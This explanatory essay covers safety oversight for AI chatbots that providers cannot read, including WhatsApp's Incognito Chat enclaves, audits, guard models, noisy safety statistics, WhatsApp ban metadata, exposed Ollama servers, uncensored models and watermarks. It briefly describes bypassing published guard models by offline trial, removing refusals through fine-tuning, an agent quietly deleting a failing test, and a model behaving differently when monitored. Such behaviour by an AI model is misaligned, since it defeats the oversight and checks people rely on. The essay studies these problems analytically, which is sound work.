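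2. The phone sends its request through a relay run by Fastly, an outside company. Fastly sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request. Meta receives the request without the address and chooses a server.
3. The enclave on that server sends the phone an attestation. If anything in it looks wrong, the phone ends the connection.
4. The phone and the enclave agree on a temporary key, and the phone uses it to encrypt the question. Meta's other computers carry the encrypted text without being able to read it.
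5. A program in the enclave decrypts the question and passes it to the language model, which runs in an enclave of its own. Other models may classify the text. The program then encrypts the answer and sends it back.
6. The enclaves keep nothing once the session is over. They don't store the conversation between questions either, so the phone sends the earlier messages again with each new one.

The third step replaces trust in Meta's staff with a check of the server's software. When the server starts, its AMD processor computes a hash of the software and signs it with a key that only that chip has. The phone checks the signature on this attestation against an AMD key stored in the WhatsApp app. It also checks that Cloudflare, another outside company, has logged the same software. The attestation must include a random number that the phone has just chosen, so that nobody can pass off an old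 attestation as new.

Some information still gets out. When a question requires current facts, the model can write up to five web searches of up to 100 characters each. Meta receives these in readable form and forwards them to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach them to an account, and users can see the searches or turn them off. But a search that combines a rare disease with the name of a small town could still identify someone. For some features, the phone also stops using the relay after Meta has chosen a server, and Meta may then see the phone's internet address. ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026) adds that WhatsApp can see that someone has opened Incognito Chat.

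Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software works well. Meta lets approved researchers examine the programs in the enclave, but it keeps the models and their standing instructions private. Researchers can therefore confirm that everyone gets the same safety model, though they cannot inspect the model itself.

The log has had problems too. TechRepublic reports that in May the security firm Secorizon looked at 40 sections of it and found that 30 had never moved past their starting point and 10 had not been set up at all. This suggests that outsiders couldn't yet rely on the log to catch Meta if it tried to read people's chats, though it doesn't mean that Meta could read them.

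### What the auditors found

Two security companies examined Private Processing before Meta announced Incognito Chat. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that its audit found 28 problems, eight of high severity. One was that the enclave read some settings after the processor had computed the hash, so a malicious Meta employee could have used those settings to load a program that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked normal. Another flaw would have let an attacker reuse an enclave's attestation on a fake server anywhere in the world after breaking into the enclave once.

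Meta patched the flaws that undermined users' privacy. Of the 28 problems, it fixed 16 completely and four partly before launch, and it chose not to fix eight minor ones.

NCC Group spent 115 person-days assessing the message summaries in the first half of 2025. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025) lists 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16. The reviewers were impressed by the design but concluded that users still have to trust Meta in some respects. Meta could hide something malicious in the parts it keeps private, or work with Fastly to identify users. Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp users, so their main incentive to act honestly is the fear of a scandal.

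Researchers have also broken enclaves of this type through physical attacks, including one that intercepts data on its way to the memory chips.

Both audits were mainly about secrecy. They give good reason to think that Meta can't casually read the chats, but little idea of how many harmful answers get past the filters.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute follows the same basic design and also lets only approved logs and measurements leave its servers. Confer, a chatbot from Signal co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, runs open-weight models in enclaves and encrypts past conversations with keys that stay with the user. Anyone can download those models and test what they refuse, which isn't possible with Meta's. But none of the three companies can read real conversations to find what its safeguards missed.

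### The moderation that is left

| Safeguard | Where it operates | What Meta learns |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses, or directs the user to help | In the enclave | Nothing |
| A classifier stops a question or an answer | In the enclave | Nothing |
| The chatbot stops responding after repeated attempts | In the enclave, or possibly on the phone | Apparently nothing |
| The user reports an answer | On the phone | Whatever the user chooses to send |

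Meta's system hides both the content and the amount of data passed between the main program and a classifier, because an observer who could see the amount might guess the classifier's verdict.

Which classifiers Meta uses is less clear. Christakis and Swire name Llama Guard 2, Code Shield and CyberSec Eval 2, but their list comes from a Meta post about Llama 3, a 2024 model. The Meta white paper mentions none of them. CyberSec Eval is a set of tests for evaluating models, so it wouldn't screen live conversations.

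The white paper mentions only models that classify text, thresholds for "integrity checks" and an integrity database. "Integrity" is Meta's usual word for enforcing its content rules. For the message summaries, Bakos Lang and colleagues describe a separate "Output Guard" model that checked each summary against Meta's standards. Incognito Chat probably has something similar.

It is unclear how the temporary block is enforced. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that the chatbot would steer people toward helpful information, then refuse, and eventually "just stop interacting with the user completely", according to Newsday. But an enclave that retains no data can count only the attempts in the conversation the phone has just sent it. Starting a new chat presumably resets the count, unless the app itself keeps a record.

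Meta also can't ban an account, the usual sanction on hosted services, because of what its owner asked, since the anonymous credential prevents Meta from connecting a request to an account. It could still ban an account because of a user's own report or activity outside the chat, and then refuse to give that account credentials.

### Mistakes that nobody counts

On an ordinary hosted service, employees can pull a random sample of conversations, decide which ones broke the rules, and compare their decisions with the filter's. They can then estimate how often the filter blocks something harmless or misses something harmful. Meta can't estimate these error rates this way for Incognito Chat because it can't draw a sample of the conversations.

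The complaints Meta does receive will mostly say that its filter is too strict. A nurse who is refused an answer about a lethal dose may well report it, but a man who asks for working malware and gets it won't. If Meta adjusts the filter according to these reports, it will almost never learn from them that the filter is too lax.

Sealing the chats also makes it harder to learn about new kinds of misuse. Christakis and Swire expect filters to miss ambiguous requests, new jailbreaks, harmful requests presented as fiction, and conversations that build up to something dangerous over many messages. They point out that filters miss these on ordinary services too. But an ordinary provider can find the failures afterwards and search its logs for more.

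Meta can still attack its own filters with invented conversations, watch for jailbreaks posted online, and study abuse of the ordinary version of Meta AI, whose conversations it can read. It can then put an improved filter in the enclave. But abuse of the ordinary version may be a poor guide to abuse of the sealed one, since careful abusers will prefer the sealed version.

Some misuse and some model faults show up only when somebody compares conversations. A fraudster could ask for a polite letter from a bank in one chat, a login page in a second, and replies to nervous customers in a third. Each request, on its own, might come from a small bank's marketing department. Similarly, if an update makes the model give one more bad answer in every 10,000, no single conversation will reveal the change.

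The lack of memory may prevent some harm, though nobody seems to have tested this. Closing the app or locking the phone ends an Incognito session, so the chatbot can't return to a delusion it encouraged the night before unless the user brings it up again. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots' claims of sentience were much more common in long conversations, and forced restarts might cut some of those conversations short.

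### Letting only the totals out

A partial remedy is to let the enclave release statistics but no conversations. Meta already exports counts of requests and errors, which it considers safe because they contain no user data. Its white paper doesn't list refusals among these counts. A daily count of refusals in each category, such as malware or self-harm, would at least show a sudden change after an update.

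Even a total can give someone away. If an employee watches the self-harm counter while only one person is using a server, an increase of one reveals what that person was discussing. The usual protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that one person's presence makes little difference to the published figure:

published count = true count + noise

In a common version, the typical size of the noise is 1/ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number the operator chooses. A smaller ε gives more privacy and less accuracy. With ε at 0.1, the published count will be within 30 of the true one about 95 percent of the time. An error of that size hardly matters if the filter stopped 5,000 requests for malware, but it can hide rare events, and the most dangerous misuse is rare. If the filter stopped four requests about a particular pathogen, the published figure could easily be 20 or minus 10.

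The protection also assumes that each person adds at most one to the count. If the enclave can't identify anyone, 500 refusals could come from 500 people or from one person running a script, so the phone or the anonymous credential would have to enforce a limit. Privacy loss also adds up with each release. For someone who appears in the count every day for a year, a daily ε of 0.1 adds up to 36.5, which guarantees very little privacy.

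A bigger source of error is probably the filter itself. Take the earlier imaginary filter, which catches 90 percent of misuse and wrongly flags 1 percent of other conversations. In a million conversations with 100 cases of misuse, it raises about 10,089 flags. An analyst who knows both error rates can work backwards:

estimated misuse = (flags − 0.01 × conversations) / (0.90 − 0.01)

This gives the correct answer, 100. But suppose the filter actually flags 1.1 percent of harmless conversations, because people in a sealed chat ask more delicate questions than people in the company's tests. It then raises about 11,089 flags, and the formula gives more than 1,200 cases. A small error in the false alarm rate makes misuse look 12 times as common as it is, and nobody can sample the conversations to correct it.

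In October 2025, Google described a system along these lines that it had built for Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on its Pixel phones. If a phone's owner has agreed to help improve the app, the phone uploads encrypted transcripts. A language model in an enclave sorts them by topic, and the enclave releases only totals with noise added. Using a language model lets analysts ask fairly open questions about the transcripts instead of counting words from a fixed list.

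Such summaries are easier to check when the right answer is known. Anthropic's Clio, which groups conversations by topic and shows analysts only the groups, recovered the mix of topics in nearly 20,000 invented conversations with 94 percent accuracy. This is encouraging for common uses, but Clio runs on conversations that Anthropic can read, and it discards small groups to protect privacy. The result is therefore little evidence of how well a sealed system would detect a handful of dangerous users.

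*Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, an essay that strongly supports the product, suggests that the enclave could choose ads to suit the conversation and release only noisy counts of how often people saw each one. The software would have to enforce these rules, and the public log would have to show any change to them. Safety statistics could be released the same way, and they seem a better reason than advertising to open a channel out of the enclave.

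The essay opposes going further by letting a classifier send suspicious conversations to human reviewers. Once a conversation leaves the enclave, it can be demanded by a court or stolen by a hacker. Users also couldn't know in advance what would trigger a review, because a classifier's verdict can depend on small differences in wording. Someone worried about mixing two medicines might therefore not ask. This is essentially the objection to scanners that report people, and it has some force here. Reporting only totals avoids the problem, but totals don't show which person needs help.

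### Guard models on other people's machines

Meta at least decides what runs in its enclaves, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a guard model and hope that people use it. Meta, Google and OpenAI have all released guard models that anyone can download.

A deployer's software typically sends each prompt to the guard model first, along with a list of forbidden categories. If the guard model labels the prompt safe, the software passes it to the main model and then has the guard model check the answer in the same way. Some guard models also accept rules written by the deployer, so a school could forbid discussion of drug doses while a pharmacy allows it.

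A willing deployer can find out how well the guard model works because, unlike Meta, it can read the conversations. If a hospital checks 300 random conversations that the guard model let through and finds nothing harmful, it can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such conversations are harmful. The hospital could report this result to the developer without sharing any conversations, but the developer depends on the hospital's goodwill unless a contract or law requires the report.

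Deployers who don't want to run the guard model can leave it out. Publishing a guard model also lets attackers try thousands of wordings on their own computers until one gets through, then use that wording against an honest deployer who runs the same guard model.

Guard models check text for harmful content, so they are poor at catching an agent that quietly deletes a failing test. The deployer needs a separate monitor of the agent's actions to catch this.

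### Making the check hard to remove

A developer could keep control of its safeguards by never letting anyone have the complete weights in usable form.

With a hardware lock, the developer encrypts the weights before giving them to the customer. The customer's machine gets the key only after an attestation shows that it has loaded approved software, including the guard model, so the customer can't run the weights without that software.

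A lock can't secure weights that are already public. It also has to stop every attempt to extract the weights, since one person who succeeds can post a copy that runs anywhere. And if it works, users can't freely retrain the model, study it or run it on an ordinary laptop, so the weights are no longer open in any way that matters to them. The lock makes more sense for a bank that wants to keep its data on its own servers and doesn't want to alter the model.

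Another approach is split inference, in which the customer's computer does most of the calculation and the provider's server does the rest. The provider can count requests and cut off a customer who breaks the rules. But a language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token may need a trip to the provider and back. If each trip takes a twentieth of a second, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 50 seconds longer. Split inference doesn't work on a network with no outside connection.

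Splitting a model so that the provider runs only part of it may not keep the customer's conversations private. The customer sends the provider lists of numbers instead of text, but researchers have reconstructed prompts from such numbers. A skilled customer might also train a replacement for the provider's part if that part is small. Holding back a large part makes the arrangement more like an ordinary hosted service.

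The provider could also ask for attested monitoring. The customer runs the model and a monitor together in an enclave, which regularly sends the provider signed totals and proof that the monitor is switched on. This would have resolved part of the dispute over Claude Gov, whose risk scores Anthropic can't see, because the company could have checked that a monitor was running without reading any prompts. But the proof covers only the copy in the enclave. A customer with an unlocked copy can use that one for anything it wants to hide, so attested monitoring is of little use without a hardware lock.

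All three methods place the enclave on the premises of the customer it is supposed to restrain, who could physically attack it. Incognito Chat mostly avoids this weakness because Meta owns the building where its enclaves run and has every reason to keep intruders out. Trail of Bits warns that AMD's protections don't fully cover advanced physical attacks. Bakos Lang and colleagues worried less about attacks that tamper with the chip, because the attacker would need physical access, special tools, expert knowledge and time. A defense ministry with its own data center has all of these, but a law firm probably doesn't and wouldn't risk its contract by trying.

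So these methods could work reasonably well with businesses that mostly intend to keep their promises. With a government, the provider may be better off keeping the model in a cloud it helps run, as OpenAI says it has done.

### No knowledge, no liability?

It isn't obvious who should be responsible for a conversation that nobody at the company can read. Christakis and Swire summarize one likely legal effect as "no knowledge, no liability". Recent lawsuits against chatbot companies depend heavily on what the company knew or should have known. The law may therefore reward companies for not monitoring their users, since monitoring creates a record that a plaintiff can use against them.

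Christakis and Swire think Meta could still face liability with the chats sealed, because a plaintiff could argue that it should have known its chatbot was dangerous. They expect the argument to shift from how Meta handled a particular conversation to how it designed the model and set its filters.

That shift seems right to me­dical devices and cars as much as to chatbots.

Courts already judge products by their design, and a carmaker can be liable for faulty brakes without having watched anyone drive. In 2025, a US judge allowed product liability claims against Character.AI over a teenage user's death to proceed, and the company settled the case in January 2026.

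A simpler view is that a company is responsible for what its own product says. Unlike a messaging service, which carries other people's words, Meta's model writes half of the conversation itself. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline was liable whether or not any employee had read the exchange.

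But the passenger had a screenshot, whereas Incognito messages disappear by default, so an injured user, or a dead user's family, may have nothing to show a court. WhatsApp lets people record and export what they send to Private Processing and what comes back, if they turn this on beforehand. Meta lists summaries and writing suggestions as the request types in these records, so they may not cover Incognito Chat. The listed contents also don't include a signature on the answer, so Meta could dispute the wording. Providers of sealed chatbots would be easier to hold to account if the enclave signed each answer and left the only copy with the user.

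### Whether the police face a new problem

Police forces have complained about encrypted messaging for years, and Christakis and Swire consider whether sealed chatbots, whose conversations the provider can't read, pose a new problem. One argument that they do is that the company takes part in the conversation. Police would be asking Meta to keep the ability to read conversations with its own product, not to expose messages between two other people. The company also produces text it can't inspect, which doesn't happen when people write to each other.

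The opposing argument is that the choice hasn't changed. A company has decided to make some content unreadable, and the law must weigh the benefit to investigators against the harm to everyone else's privacy and security. Swire has long argued that the police exaggerate how much encryption hinders them, because they can now get location records, metadata, cloud backups and much else that earlier detectives never had.

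That argument is weaker for someone who has confided only in a chatbot. When two people plan a crime over WhatsApp, the police may find the messages on either phone, or one of the two may talk. A chatbot can't be a witness, and the user's copy of the conversation may be gone. But Meta can train its model to refuse to help, which it can't do with a criminal's friend on WhatsApp.

The police will also point out that a sealed service can't warn them about potential violence. OpenAI has referred some users to the authorities, but it was criticized for not doing so before the Tumbler Ridge killings in Canada in February 2026. The case shows why a provider might want to see signs of violence, but also that seeing them doesn't guarantee that anyone will call the police.

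### Talking to a machine in private

*Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* argues against monitoring these conversations. People ask chatbots about test results, debts and failing marriages, often to work out what they think, and the essay argues that the law should treat this more like private reflection than like ordinary cloud data. It compares chats the provider can't read with legal privilege, where a lawyer can't disclose what the lawyer never knew, and expresses the hope that courts will be more willing to protect conversations that the provider has made technically private.

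The comparison with private thought is persuasive for what the user writes, but less so for the model's answers. A person who types out a violent fantasy and then feels ashamed of it has done nothing that the police should hear about, and might never have written it with someone watching. But unlike a diary, a model can correct a recipe for explosives or reinforce a user's belief that his neighbors are plotting against him. Lawyers and therapists also respond to what they are told in confidence, and in many places they can break that confidence to prevent serious violence.

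Users' messages and the model's answers can have different rules. Meta can keep what users write private and still let independent testers put thousands of invented questions to the same model and filters, then publish how often the answers were dangerous. Those tests would show how the system responds to such questions, but not how often real users ask them.

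## Metadata and public traces

Meta can see that a WhatsApp account opened five minutes ago has just sent 100 messages, even though it can't read them. Outsiders can also learn from what people leave in public, such as open chat groups, altered AI models posted for download, and AI servers that anyone on the internet can reach.

### How WhatsApp bans accounts

WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) describes checks at three points in an account's life, and the company's monthly reports for India still list the same three.

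WhatsApp first checks for abusive accounts at registration. Every user needs a phone number, and WhatsApp compares the number, internet address and mobile carrier with those of accounts it has already banned. Someone who registers hundreds of accounts from one computer network therefore stands out. In 2019, about 20 percent of bans happened at registration, before the account had sent anything.

The second check covers how an account sends messages. WhatsApp immediately bans a new account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds. A new account that writes to dozens of people who don't have its number is harder to judge, because it may belong to a spammer or to someone announcing a new number. In that case, the software also takes into account how suspicious the registration looked. A missing "typing" notice at the top of a chat is another clue, because some automated programs fail to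 trigger it.

The third check uses reports and blocks from users. WhatsApp gives these more weight when they concern a first message from a stranger, to guard against organized false complaints.

These checks run on WhatsApp's servers, so a modified app can't switch them off as it can the forwarding limit.

Profile names and photos aren't end-to-end encrypted, so WhatsApp can examine those too. In January 2026, it began investigating "digital arrest" scams in India, in which callers pose as police officers and threaten to arrest people who don't pay. Government agencies had flagged about 3,800 accounts, and WhatsApp looked for others with the same police logos, official-sounding names, reused media or shared infrastructure. It banned more than 9,400 accounts in 12 weeks, according to The Pioneer's *WhatsApp Bans 9,400 Accounts in India Over Digital Arrest Scams* (2026). A court filing quoted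 by LawChakra (2026) describes the method as starting from "seed signals", mapping the network around them and acting against all of it. This catches accounts that nobody has reported, but it could catch an innocent person who shares a network with scammers.

### What the ban figures show

India's rules require WhatsApp to publish monthly figures, which give the most detailed public picture of its bans.

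| Period | Accounts banned in India | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 28 million | 2.3 million |
| 2023 | 76 million | 6.3 million |
| 2024 | about 92 million | 7.7 million |
| January to October 2025 | about 98 million | 9.8 million |
| April 2026 | 5.5 million | 5.5 million |

The totals through 2024 come from Commsrisk, those for 2025 from Visit in Rajasthan's *WhatsApp scams*, and the latest from Republic World's *WhatsApp's Crackdown Intensifies* (2026). Meta says WhatsApp bans tens of millions of accounts a month worldwide, up from about two million in 2019.

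The ban count for April 2026 is 44 percent lower than the one for April 2025. This could be because there were fewer scammers or because they got better at looking like ordinary users, and the count alone can't show which.

About a quarter of WhatsApp's bans in India in April 2026 came before any user had complained. In 2019, WhatsApp said that more than 75 percent of the accounts it banned had no *recent* report, which is a looser standard than no report at all, so the two shares aren't comparable. The newer figure suggests that WhatsApp mostly uses metadata in India alongside user reports, not in place of them.

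The error rate is also unclear. In June 2025, WhatsApp received 16,069 ban appeals through its official complaints channel in India and acted on 756 of them, or about 5 percent, according to NDTV's *WhatsApp Suspends Over 9.8 Million Accounts In India In June*. But people can also appeal in the app, and some who lose an account unfairly will not appeal at all.

On August 3, 2026, WhatsApp locked some users out while it checked their "account activity and device info", which it said typically takes up to 24 hours (The Pioneer, *Several WhatsApp users say their accounts 'put under review'*, 2026). One of them said her work depended on the app. A spokesperson said, "Sometimes we get this wrong" (The Hitavada, *Several WhatsApp users say accounts ‘put under review’*, 2026), but the company didn't specify what had triggered the reviews (Hindustan Times, *WhatsApp reacts as multiple accounts, including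 in India, put under review*, 2026).

Metadata works well for detecting abuse that depends on volume. A scammer who needs to reach 10,000 strangers has to behave unusually, and he loses a phone number each time he is banned. But a man who threatens his former wife sends an ordinary number of messages to someone he knows, and two people who trade abuse images may look like any other pair of friends.

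### Joining public groups

Researchers can read actual messages by joining groups with public invitation links. They search websites and social media for the links, join from a phone set up for the purpose, and copy the messages that the phone receives and decrypts. Software then uses perceptual hashes to match copies of the same picture and count how often each picture appeared.

Data from public WhatsApp groups shows what circulates in those groups, who posts it and how quickly it moves between them, but not what circulates elsewhere. According to WhatsApp's 2019 figure, about 90 percent of messages go from one person to another, so even a complete record of every public group would cover less than a tenth of all messages.

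That tenth wouldn't be typical either, because people who advertise a group to strangers often want to promote their politics or sell something. For example, most of the distinct images sent to the 2019 Indian election tipline never appeared in the public groups. If 5 percent of the pictures in public groups are false, the share in family chats could be much higher or lower, and sampling more public groups wouldn't show which.

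### AI servers left open to the internet

The developer of a downloaded AI model has no equivalent of WhatsApp's account data, but some people who run their own models accidentally make them visible.

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models. It normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the whole internet. Security researchers at SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys searched for such computers over 293 days and recorded which models and features each one advertised. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. A little over 30 percent of the hosts were in China, according to The Hacker News's coverage of the study (2026).

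Many of these hosts were short-lived. The researchers saw 36 percent of them only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three quarters of the observations. Nearly half of all hosts advertised that their models could use tools, such as running code or connecting to other software. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth of GLM-5.3's size, so the scan is weak evidence of how people use the most capable open-weight models.

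This metadata is an even poorer guide to misuse, because the researchers didn't see what anyone asked the models. They found at least 201 hosts, about one in 900, with standing instructions that removed safety limits. SentinelOne treats this as a minimum, since many instructions weren't visible. A host with such instructions could belong to a scammer, a novelist or a safety researcher. The owner may not even be the one misusing it, since a stranger who finds an open server can use it to write spam.

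The scan probably missed many more servers than it found. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone had more than 3 million downloads a month in late 2025, about 17 times the number of hosts that the scan found in almost ten months. The comparison is rough because automated systems download the same files repeatedly, and one home computer may count as several hosts if its internet address changes. Still, Ollama keeps models private by default, and people also run models with other programs. Banks, armies and careful criminals would normally keep their servers out of reach of any scan.

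### Models with their safeguards removed

Some people who remove a model's safeguards publish the result. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and Casper put the number at about 7,000 in late 2025. That is roughly 0.3 percent of the 2.1 million model repositories that Xu and colleagues collected from Hugging Face in October 2025. The number has probably grown since then because developers have released many more models to alter.

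The usual way to find these models is to search names and descriptions for words such as "uncensored". This can count the same model several times if people have posted compressed copies, and it misses models whose publishers don't use such words. Testing every model would be more reliable, but Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of new ones may appear in a day and that they vary too much in design for one simple test.

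The count shows that many people want models that don't refuse requests, but not why. A popular altered model may have thousands of users who write violent fiction and a few who write malware.

Nobody can count the altered models that people keep private. Making one takes little effort. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples undid methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Someone with a serious criminal purpose has no reason to publish an altered model, so the most worrying ones may well be missing from any count of published models.

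### Recognizing a model by its watermark or ancestry

A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies a model or the text it writes. In one common method for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into a "green" half and a "red" half at each step, and the model slightly favors the green ones. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green words. If g of the n words in a passage are green, the passage scores

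z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

Ordinary text scores around zero. If 70 percent of 200 words are green, the score is 5.7, which ordinary text would reach about once in 100 million passages.

A company that hosts a model can add this preference while its software picks each word. Someone who downloads the model controls that software and can skip this step, so the developer has to train the preference into the weights instead.

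Ordinary changes to a model can weaken a watermark embedded in its parameters. The watermark consists of small differences spread across many parameters, and the quality of the model's answers doesn't depend on them. Fine-tuning on unmarked text pulls the model's word choices toward that text. Compression rounds the parameters, which can erase small differences, and merging the model with an unmarked one dilutes them. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which such changes made watermarks undetectable.

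If fine-tuning lowers the share of green words from 70 to 55 percent, the same 200-word passage scores only 1.4, which about 9 percent of ordinary passages would also reach. A detector would then need 1,600 words instead of 100 to reach a score of 4.

A strong watermark score suggests which model wrote a passage, but not who was using it. Even the evidence about the model isn't conclusive, since people can forge these signals as well as remove them, as Bengio and colleagues warn. A low score means very little, because the text might come from a person, an altered model or a model that never had a watermark. Most open-weight models may never have had one. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded models of 2025 and found no mention of watermarks or other ways to trace a model, though some developers may use them without saying so.

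An ancestry test compares the parameters of two models. Training starts from random numbers, so models trained separately end up with unrelated parameters, while a fine-tuned copy stays fairly close to the original. The test can show that a supposedly new model is an altered copy of an old one. It could also help link adapted models to license terms that their publishers failed to pass on.

The test is less useful when somebody has merged several models or tried to disguise the copy. It can also fail when a developer trains a new model on an old one's answers, which passes on abilities without copying parameters. Checking all of Hugging Face would require millions of comparisons. If the test wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 10,000, two million comparisons would produce about 200 false matches.

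Most ancestry tests need the suspect model's weights, and the rest need its answers. A model on a private server provides neither, so these tests mainly help explain how public models are related.

### Hosted misuse as a guide to hidden misuse

A developer can also study misuse of the models it hosts and assume that people do similar things with downloaded ones. In 2025, OpenAI reported that scammers in Cambodia had used ChatGPT to write text messages with links to WhatsApp chats. The scammers sent people to Telegram, offered them money to like TikTok videos, and eventually asked them to deposit cryptocurrency, according to The Signal's *Meta bans nearly 7 million WhatsApp accounts* (2025). Meta said that scammers move between services so that each has "only a limited view" of the scam.

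Scammers could easily write their messages with a downloaded model instead of one of OpenAI's. OpenAI would then see nothing, but WhatsApp could still notice the accounts to which they direct victims. WhatsApp banned 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centers in the first half of 2025, according to TRT World's *WhatsApp bans over 6.8M scam-linked accounts*. Misuse that has to reach strangers leaves traces on other services whichever model the scammers use, but someone who asks a model how to make a poison may leave none.

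Misuse of hosted models is a reasonable guide to what people try with downloaded models, but not to how often they try it. A provider that catches 1,000 scam operations on its hosted model could be missing 500 or 20,000 on downloaded models, and its own records would be consistent with either number. The number is 500 if the provider catches half of the hosted operations and a quarter as many use downloaded models. It is 20,000 if the provider catches a tenth of them and twice as many use downloaded models.

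The bias could also go either way. Bans push some abusers toward downloaded models, but hosted models attract others because they are usually more capable and easier to use. For hacking, misuse of hosted models is a useful early warning because open-weight models trail closed ones by only months. Attacks that criminals now attempt with the best hosted models may be possible with downloaded ones within the year.

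Hosted use is probably a better guide to a model's faults in settings the provider cannot observe than to its misuse there. A model that misquotes contracts will usually do so wherever it runs, unless a deployer has retrained it or it behaves differently when it detects monitoring.

### What the traces give away

Metadata can sometimes reveal as much as the messages would. If a woman writes to a cancer clinic, then to her sister and then to a lawyer who handles wills, an observer can guess what the messages were about. Defenders of these methods usually point out that nobody opens a private conversation, which is an important protection but doesn't prevent such guesses.

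ProPublica's *How Facebook Undermines Privacy Protections for Its 2 Billion WhatsApp Users* reports that WhatsApp gives metadata to law enforcement and, under a valid order, shows in real time whom a person is messaging. Such data helped prosecutors build a case against a US Treasury employee who had leaked documents to BuzzFeed News. Even without the text, investigators could see that her phone and a reporter's had exchanged about 70 messages in about 20 minutes.

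The most reliable safeguard is to collect less data. Signal deliberately collects much less metadata than WhatsApp, so it has less to hand over, but also less to use against spammers. Another safeguard is to delete records quickly. WhatsApp needs only a few minutes of data to stop an account sending 100 messages in 15 seconds, though it needs older records to recognize repeat offenders. In India, however, WhatsApp has apparently agreed to keep data from deleted accounts for at least 180 days to help police investigations, according to Scroll.

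Indian officials also complain that WhatsApp won't tell them which phone numbers it has banned, so they can't check its figures. Their complaint is reasonable, but a full list would give the government the names of millions of people whom WhatsApp's software suspected, some wrongly. An independent auditor could check a random sample of bans instead.

Research in public groups raises a problem of consent. Anyone can join these groups, but a member who posts about a sick child probably doesn't expect a university to store the message. Researchers commonly replace phone numbers with hashes, but this is weak protection because a good graphics card can hash all 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers in seconds and look for matches. Adding a key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Researchers can also keep only items that appeared in several groups, which removes most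 personal messages and loses little information about viral ones.

Scans for open AI servers reach computers in people's homes without permission, although they collect only information available to any visitor. Publishing the addresses would give attackers a list of targets, so SentinelOne sensibly reports totals instead. It recommends that owners protect these servers with passwords and network controls. Owners who do so will be safer, and later scans will mostly miss their servers.

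Tracking altered models can expose legitimate research. Safety researchers remove refusals to find out what a model could do if misused, as Thinking Machines did before it released Inkling. A website's or government's list of everyone who had published an "uncensored" model would include those researchers. Casper and colleagues note that some major developers of open-weight models already hinder good-faith testing with legal or technical obstacles. Publishing totals without names would avoid most of this harm, and a website could contact a publisher privately before removing a model.

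Watermarks could become more intrusive than any of these methods. A developer can mark each copy of a model differently, and if it also checks names at download, it could trace a piece of text to the person who downloaded the copy that produced it. This might help catch a scammer, but it could also identify the author of an anonymous political pamphlet. A watermark that is the same in every copy would still help show which model wrote the pamphlet, without identifying a particular person.
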